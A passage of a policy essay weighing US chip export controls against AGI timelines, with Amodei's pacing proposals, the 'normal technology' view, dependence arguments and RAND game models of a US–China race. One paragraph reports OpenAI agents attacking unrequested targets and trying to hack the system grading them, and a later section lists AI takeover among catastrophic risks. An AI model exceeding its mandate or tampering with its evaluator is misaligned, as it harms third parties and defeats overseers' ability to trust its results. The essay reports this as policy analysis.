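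Amodei also relies on timing to answer the fear that controls will push China to make its own chips. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he expected the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within the next several years, while China still could not produce frontier chips in quantity. On that view, it hardly matters if a ban gives China a better chip industry in the late 2030s. Anthropic also doubts that controls have pushed China to make its own chips, because the Chinese government was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began.

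The first of these replies works only if the threshold is near. If AGI is fifteen years away, China has time to build the industry that a ban encouraged, and the United States might cross the threshold with less leverage than if it had kept selling. Restricting the machines that make chips is a partial hedge. Immersion lithography systems print the fine patterns on chips. According to *The Lithography Lever*, China imported about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of what the Dutch manufacturer ASML exported, and if this continues, it could approach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Cutting off sales and servicing could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s, so restricting these machines would be useful even if Amodei's dates are too early.

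### Controls as a way to afford slowing down

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he still worried about a race between the United States and China. He said that if the two countries were equally matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep advancing AI because it has so much economic and military value. He went further in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies should slow down.

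Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their performance. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend.

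But Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, according to the summary of the passage in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei expects those projects either to lose control of their AI or to use it for military domination. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, objects that Amodei treats AI as an obedient tool whenever he discusses China, despite having warned elsewhere that it may escape control. This is not quite fair, because Amodei names loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard's objection is stronger when he asks how a better model would lead to military dominance without the factories, energy and supply chains that drones require.

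The limit can be written as a small budget. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *d* the months that American companies give up by slowing, and *s* the months that controls cost Chinese companies. The lead that remains is

*L* − *d* + *s*.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate, from his November essay, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and the slowdown sets American companies back 18 months, controls must delay China by nine months just to leave the two countries level. Without controls, the "extra year or two" is not achievable.

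A lead of 12 to 24 months would give American companies that time to wait, but the United States would have used up its lead by the end. Amodei nonetheless wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. American companies can wait without shrinking the lead only if controls keep delaying China in the meantime.

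ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead by less than this budget implies. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' fewer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Part of *s* would then come without new controls. According to ChinaTalk, limiting American compute would shrink the lead more but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the United States could begin to slow down before tightening any controls, and premise 6 is too strong.

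### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) both summarise:

1. Companies assess the risks of training a frontier model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
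2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test these models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. If a model's abilities pass set limits, the company may have to stop training or running it until its safeguards have improved to match.

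Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend it. As long as a generation of models takes many months to build, the wait would slow research only a little, because older models could keep helping with research during it. The wait would matter most near full recursive self-improvement (RSI). If models could build their successors in a week, a 60-day wait would limit a company to about five generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, would allow about 17.

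In the same essay, Amodei asks for tighter controls on China. He writes that the United States can get "the best of both worlds" by regulating at home while blocking chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access, protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, and cracking down on distillation, as quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He endorses the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

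These bills would work at different speeds. The AI OVERWATCH Act would affect the next chips China tries to buy. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), the act would require officials to refuse licences for anything more powerful than the H200 and give Congress 30 days to review other sales of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make smuggling easier to detect. The MATCH Act, which covers the lithography machines, would have its main effect years later. None of the three mainly targets distillation, although by the estimates above it has narrowed the American lead more than smuggling and rented chips have.

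### Where supporters disagree

Anthropic writes that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who puts them to use and whose technology other countries adopt. Others who favour controls do speak of winning. The Hindustan Times article argues for keeping an authoritarian regime from winning "the race to superintelligence", and Harithas' *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats AGI as a prize for whoever builds it first.

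A government can justify great sacrifices for a few years if there is a finish line after which it can relax. Otherwise, it has to maintain controls, and the alliances that enforce them, indefinitely. Anthropic's position on this is not entirely consistent. A lead that compounds until nobody can close it would amount to a finish line, and under premise 4 such a lead is possible.

Supporters also want the lead for different purposes. Amodei wants time for safety work. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects stronger controls to improve America's bargaining position if it ever seeks an AI treaty with China. A government that wants to bargain needs controls it can offer to lift, so the Hindustan Times article favors letting Chinese companies rent some compute from trusted providers that can switch it off. Someone who expects a compounding lead to decide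 the contest would see little reason to offer China anything.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how strict the rules should be. Amodei cites Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as sharing his view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But after the November rule, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits.

### The commercial interest

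Anthropic would gain from some of the policies it asks for. The Newsmax opinion column *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) argues that limiting foreign sales reduces demand for scarce chips, making them easier to get and perhaps cheaper for a few large American laboratories. Controls on China also weaken competitors whose cheap models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor reported that Sacks has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about the proposed domestic rules, which he thinks only companies with many lawyers could afford to follow.

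Anthropic replies that the rules would bind Anthropic itself. The framework it published in June covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and would not require testing for less capable models built by start-ups and universities, according to The Next Web (2026). He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

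This is a better defence of the domestic rules than of the export controls, because Anthropic would bear part of the cost of a waiting period, while Nvidia and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost of a chip ban. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its factual claims, especially about distillation, where much of the public evidence comes from the companies whose models were copied. Readers can check some of the case without relying on those companies. Epoch AI measured the seven-month gap, and the Institute for Progress based its estimate of the value of distillation partly on experiments by DeepSeek.

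## The case against making policy on a threshold

People who oppose basing chip policy on a threshold usually make one of three claims: the threshold is far off, there is no threshold, or a country gains more by getting its technology adopted than by building the best model first. They often treat these claims as a single argument. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 post in which David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI were wrong. That summer he also defended chip sales to China as a way to take customers from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. But people can want to weaken Huawei, or refuse to sell chips to a military rival, whatever pace of AI progress they expect.

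### The threshold is far off

Brookings' February 2026 commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* takes its starting point from supporters of tight controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* a month earlier that much of chip policy depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus for a long time. They wrote that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would struggle to copy it quickly, so Washington should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as tightly as it can enforce.

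Brookings accepts that reasoning but disputes the forecast. According to the commentary, larger models trained on more data were bringing only modest gains on some benchmarks, and the leading models were hard to tell apart. Brookings expected further progress to come from applications, such as tools for programmers and lawyers. It also said that the Chinese company Zhipu had already built a model with similar coding ability using only Chinese chips. If superintelligence is not close, a strict ban mainly shuts American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market. The commentary therefore supports the looser H200 rules.

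ICLE, a law and economics research centre, makes the same argument with rough dates in its summary *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. It argues that controls could hold China back if transformative AI is two or three years away, but would backfire if it is a decade or more away. ICLE wants rules that officials can adapt as the technology changes.

Anyone who thinks, but isn't certain, that the threshold is distant should favor selling chips under conditions that officials can tighten later. Limiting the number of chips sold works better for this than requiring them to be a generation old, because a buyer can make up for older chips by buying more. For this reason, a former adviser to the Biden administration's commerce secretary wants the rules to keep America ahead in total compute, according to AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*.

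This position is flawed because it still bases policy on a threshold. Brookings would loosen controls because of one forecast and Anthropic would tighten them because of another, so either may have to change its recommendation when the evidence changes. By November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports doubts about the evidence.

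"Not imminent" is also too weak a condition, because chips sold now stay in use for years. Suppose a chip stays in use for five years, and AI has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in any one year. The chance that AI reaches it in that time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A government could reasonably think AI is unlikely to reach the threshold next year and still see a substantial chance that it will do so while chips sold now are in use.

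Sacks's evidence from August 2025 has a different flaw, which is that it also fits the theory he was arguing against. He observed that the leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking each other, which he thought a rapid take-off would make impossible. But people who expect a take-off expect one company to pull far ahead only once AI does most of the research. Sacks also said that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

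### There is no threshold

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant. They contrast their view with one that treats AI almost as a separate species.

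Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had come to agree with it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. They argue that AI's effects are slow to arrive because, after a model gains an ability, companies have to build products around it, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects this to take decades. The pair's essay "AGI is not a milestone", which they list among their most important in *At a glance*, makes the point in its title.

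In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research AI now carries out, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI, automating them fully, automating a whole process, making faster progress and improving recursively are all different things. Many software companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects research to go the same way. He thinks AI will take over any task that somebody can specify, but people will still do the work in between that nobody can write down, and this will limit the pace of research. He also suspects that researchers who consult similar models will come to have similar ideas.

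A government that accepts this argument has no deadline to meet, but it can still restrict chips on other grounds. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that chip export controls are "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely make. They think controls are much less useful for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, because rival states can match the best models within months. They prefer to counter misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety does not depend on one chokepoint.

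They also demand stronger justification for extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three marks. Such an intervention acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. Chip controls have at least the first two marks. The rule of November 2026 arguably has the third in part, since it took effect before the public could comment and rests on legal authority that lawyers dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan might find it less modest, by their own test, than the controls they were writing about in May.

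### Controlling only military uses

The narrowest policy that fits the gradual view is to let ordinary Chinese companies buy chips but refuse military users. This is difficult because both can use the same chips. Gregory Allen, who helped to develop AI weapons at the US Department of Defense, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China, some of them going to military research organisations.

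Lawful sales raise the same problem. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 H200-class chips to Alibaba and 150,000 to Tencent and its subsidiaries. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military, the Associated Press reported. A military-only control that disqualifies buyers with such ties excludes much of China's technology industry and starts to look like a general ban. If the control allows sales to these buyers, officials need some way to find out what they do with the chips after delivery.

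*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests that BIS specify how well a chip must resist smuggling and misuse to qualify for lighter rules, and let manufacturers decide how to meet that standard. This could make a narrow control more practical. But misuse is harder to prevent than smuggling, because confirming that a chip is in Alibaba's data centre does not show whether Alibaba is using it to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system.

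### Where the gradual view has softened

Slow adoption is a better reason to expect gradual change in the economy than in AI research or cyberattacks. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, without persuading customers to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can also use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

Narayanan has also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement (RSI). O'Reilly earlier quoted him as saying that even RSI would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow diffusion. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he was defending his framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as RSI. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his September note he went further, calling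 full RSI the point at which people could lose control and a better target for regulation than compute or superintelligence.

The best-known opponents of thresholds now accept that one might exist. Narayanan's concession supports rules on how AI companies use models to build other models, much like Amodei's waiting period. It supports chip controls only if those companies' rivals would otherwise reach full recursive self-improvement first, which he does not argue.

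### Adoption and dependence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has continued to defend chip sales to China. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he wrote in a statement to Congress on 1 December, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He fears that if American companies stay out of China, Huawei will improve its chips in a protected home market and then sell them to the rest of the world. If other countries build on American chips instead, American companies gain customers and Washington gains influence over technical standards.

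Sacks has made much the same case. In 2025 he said that diffusion "is how technology companies win" and that America should want its technology to become the standard, according to MeriTalk. In January 2026 he warned that too much pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). That worry makes most sense if adoption decides the race.

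Taken to its conclusion, the dependence argument favours selling even the best chips freely, because a customer who can buy only second-rate American chips has a reason to help a domestic supplier improve. In AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025), Huang said that China will not accept degraded chips, so American companies should offer the most competitive ones they can. But in the same conversation he wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first". *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that Sacks defended selling the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, by calling it a "deprecated chip". Both men therefore want to sell chips that China will keep buying but that will still leave it behind, and it is not obvious that any chip can do both.

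The argument about adoption is also separate from the argument about dependence. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations believes that the country that puts AI to use will come out ahead, rather than the one that reaches the frontier first. But in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, published by the Council, he rejects Nvidia's argument for keeping China dependent. He points out that spreading a frontier model through an economy takes data centres and power. If so, selling China chips helps it adopt AI, and a government that thinks adoption decides the contest has a reason to withhold them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also stresses diffusion, but it recommends keeping controls on chips and adding controls on cloud access and the use of finished models.

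Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in sales to China. On a 2025 earnings call, Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was effectively closed to American companies (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied to keep new limits on such sales out of last year's defence bill. She also said that he had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for Trump's ballroom (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang told the hearing that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics"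 (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, whether or not the buyer comes to depend on it, so its enthusiasm for these sales is not evidence that dependence works.

Anthropic has money at stake on the other side. It was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and investors are more likely to pay that if they believe AI is about to improve itself. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and chip export controls, according to Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026). Anthropic says the group cannot use the money to influence elections.

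### Would China stay dependent?

Amodei answered the dependence argument in January 2026, writing, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" (quoted in The Korea Times). He thinks China will build its own chips regardless, and that American ones only help it in the meantime. China's spending supports his view. In December 2025, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for chip subsidies, on top of an earlier estimated $145 billion, according to House testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models now and do not appear to alter China's push to replace American technology.

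Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported how the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan replied to this. He argued that American chip sales to China take revenue from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which slows their development. This is a stronger argument than Huang's because it holds even if China stops depending on Nvidia, as long as Huawei is weaker by then than it would have been with the whole market to itself. Axios suggested that Beijing might have drawn the same conclusion, since it had just told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

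But if Beijing understands the plan, it can refuse to take part. Days after Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). He thought this was because they wanted "semiconductor independence" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Beijing later restricted H200 sales, as Nvidia confirmed in August 2026.

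Beijing can admit American chips while Huawei cannot make enough, and shut them out once Huawei can. The United States would then sell chips mostly when Chinese officials think that China gains more from using them than Huawei loses. Those officials may misjudge, but Krishnan's argument works only if they do. Subsidies weaken the argument further, because a chipmaker that the state pays to grow can survive losing customers.

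The case for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips is stronger for rented chips than for sold ones, because Washington can withdraw access to a rental. A column in the Hindustan Times argues that letting Chinese developers use offshore data centres was a deliberate trade-off, which drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let the United States see the data going in and out. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute, and Chinese companies had come to depend on them. The column cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

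Hawks can answer that Chinese companies used the rented chips to catch up in the meantime, and that the leverage was worth having only if Washington was willing to use it. Using the leverage also weakens it, because a company that has lost its rented chips once will be slow to rely on them again. Even so, a government that believed dependence gave it leverage would rather rent chips to Chinese companies than sell them. The Trump administration chose nearly the reverse in November.

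## The case against racing, whatever the date

Some people who think a threshold may be near draw the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. They argue that if AI could soon escape control or upset the nuclear balance, the danger comes from hurrying, so governments should seek restraint or agreement no matter when AGI is due. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A state that races avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow its rivals'. By this definition, a chip ban meant to keep China from AGI is part of racing. Amodei wants to deny chips to China but also to pace American companies, so he accepts only that part.

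### How racing adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant most of the case for racing. They suppose that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and they still think racing harms even the likely winner. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with goals of their own take over.
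- Somebody uses obedient AGI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival's project.
- A series of disruptions leads to the collapse of society.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems that each do what they are told.

Alignment research addresses only the first of the five dangers. If, for illustration, the dangers were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Solving alignment completely would lower that only to about 19 per cent. Addressing the other four requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the models are.

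People who favour racing argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI also slows safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability before better ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities also help little if the developer will not stop when a model fails them.

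*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the race. Abiri says this idea assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. Against the first assumption, he cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is a good argument for keeping safety rules at home, but it does not count against chip controls. A hawk could read the same figures as a reason to stop smuggling and distillation.

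The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, attacks the controls. It says they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and have kept China out of any agreement on AI safety. It also warns that as AGI approaches, neither country will know how close the other is, and either may consider attacking the other's data centres. If Beijing believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. The essay quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US–China race "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

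The argument about Taiwan becomes more serious the closer AGI seems, so a forecast of AGI in 2028 does not automatically favour tighter controls. Two of the essay's other claims are weaker. The first is that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to the military, but the Pentagon has identified Alibaba and Tencent as having such ties. The second is that American policy will keep preventing progress on safety with China, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), even though the controls remained in force.

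### A model of the race, with numbers

Whether a country should hold back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice as a simple game. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

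The country that builds AGI first gets *A*. The other gets *B*, its benefit from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for accidents, misuse or war, whoever wins. One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

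| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Let *K* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a country gains from being more likely to finish first if it accelerates. If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates gains *K* but loses *c*. If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating gains it *K* with no further loss. Accelerating is therefore the best reply to a rival that accelerates, no matter how dangerous AGI is.

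Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so *K* is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives one country's payoff at two levels of risk:

| Choices | Low risk (*c* = 10) | High risk (*c* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

At low risk, the country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival does not accelerate, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *c* is less than *K*.

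When risk is high, the country's best choice depends on its rival's. If the rival stays at baseline, staying there too is worth 60 and accelerating only 44. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 20 and staying at baseline −4. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and nothing in the game moves the countries from one to the other.

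The payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If the rival stays at baseline with probability *q*, holding back is better when *q* is greater than *K*/*c*. With *c* at 40, the country has to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will stay at baseline. With *c* at 100, it has to be more than 24 per cent sure. With *c* at 10, the country gains by accelerating even if it is certain of its rival's restraint.

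The two countries must also agree about the danger. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will then accelerate whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to accelerate too. Convincing the other government that AGI is dangerous can therefore matter as much as convincing one's own.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them and both countries keep the pace they first chose. Let *r* be the chance that it arrives in a given round, and *m* the extra benefit a country gets from staying at baseline, rather than accelerating alone, in a round without AGI. Restraint is stable if

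*r* / (1 − *r*) × (*K* − *c*) < *m*.

With *c* at 10, *K* − *c* is 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, *m* has to be greater than about 1.6, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it has to be greater than 14, so restraint is harder when AGI is nearer. With *c* at 40, *K* − *c* is −16 and the effect reverses. The nearer AGI is, the larger the short-term rewards for accelerating can be before restraint fails. A near date is therefore a reason for restraint only if both countries think the danger of hurrying outweighs the advantage of coming first.

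If a country can react to what its rival did in earlier rounds, it can threaten to accelerate permanently if the rival accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and that both countries do better in the meantime if they both go slowly than if they both race. But it works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

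Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar table to conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the table doesn't support that much confidence. They score mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 1 and being the only one to hold back at 0. On these scores, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races, so it still has reason to race if it has any doubt about its rival. Their conclusion holds only if racing alone scores below 3. Their own list of dangers supports a lower score, since an AI that escapes control can harm the country that built it even if nobody else was racing.

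The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, but chip controls are meant to make them unequal. Suppose America's advantage in compute gives it an 80 per cent chance of being first if neither country accelerates, and 90 per cent if only America does. Accelerating then raises its expected payoff by only 8 points (0.1 × the 80-point gap between first and second place), so it should hold back at a much lower level of risk. This supports Amodei's view that a lead makes it easier to hold back. But China's expected payoff when neither country races falls from 60 to 36, which gives it more reason to undermine America's lead by other means.

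### Deterrence, and riding out the transition

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes such attacks in its model. If the United States and China play the game once, they sabotage each other, although their economies would grow most if they cooperated. Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also make the rivalry less stable. Root sees a possible route to cooperation when the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

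Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Their "Superintelligence Strategy" has three parts, according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: stopping the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and other AI capabilities, making sure others do not reach superintelligence first, and deterrence. They call the deterrent mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence would disable the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none tries to build superintelligence. States would therefore limit everyone's AI through threats rather than a treaty.

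Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because it could buy time for safety work, but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let a developer advance without a huge data centre that others can find and attack. Developers will also protect their projects against hackers and spies. If they succeed, missiles will be the only remaining threat, and a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden model might fire them. MAIM also requires each government to believe that the others would attack.

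*Promoting Stability* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centres on resilience. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces even as those forces change quickly, without trying to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

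In the RAND game, such preparations would raise *B*, the payoff for coming second. If *B* rises from 20 to 60 for both countries, *K* falls from 24 to 12, and with *c* at 40 each needs to be only 30 per cent sure that the other will show restraint. Some evidence suggests that beliefs about coming first affect what officials would do. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants imagined that AGI had arrived, and those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual processes.

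Rideout needs no agreement with China and no forecast of when AGI will arrive, which makes it easier to adopt than any treaty. But it doesn't change the pace of AI development, so it does less about the danger that developers lose control of their own systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to covering that danger. Jackson measures success by a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that handles accidents well could overtake one with better models.

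### Is China racing to the same threshold?

The argument for racing assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor its known pattern of investment shows that it is racing to build AGI. They add that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that China cares more about deploying frontier models widely than about developing them.

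China's official statements in 2026 are consistent with this. In July, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own abilities.

But some Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of Alibaba in February 2025. Beijing's chip subsidies are weak evidence of whether it wants AGI, because it would need chips even if it wanted only widespread use of AI.

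The signs that China is not racing are also what we would expect if it could not yet race. A government short of chips would have reason to let others pay for frontier research, copy what works and concentrate on using it. A company that is behind can win users by giving its models away. The evidence does suggest that China had no crash programme for AGI in 2025, but we can infer little from it about what China would do with five times as much compute.

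In the RAND game, China's aims affect America's best choice only if the risk is high. If *c* is less than *K*, the United States gains by accelerating even when China holds back. If *c* is greater than *K* and China is not racing, the United States has a strong reason not to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that American racing would convince Beijing that it has to race too. Chip controls could have the same effect if American officials justify them by citing a race to AGI.

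### Limits on everyone's compute

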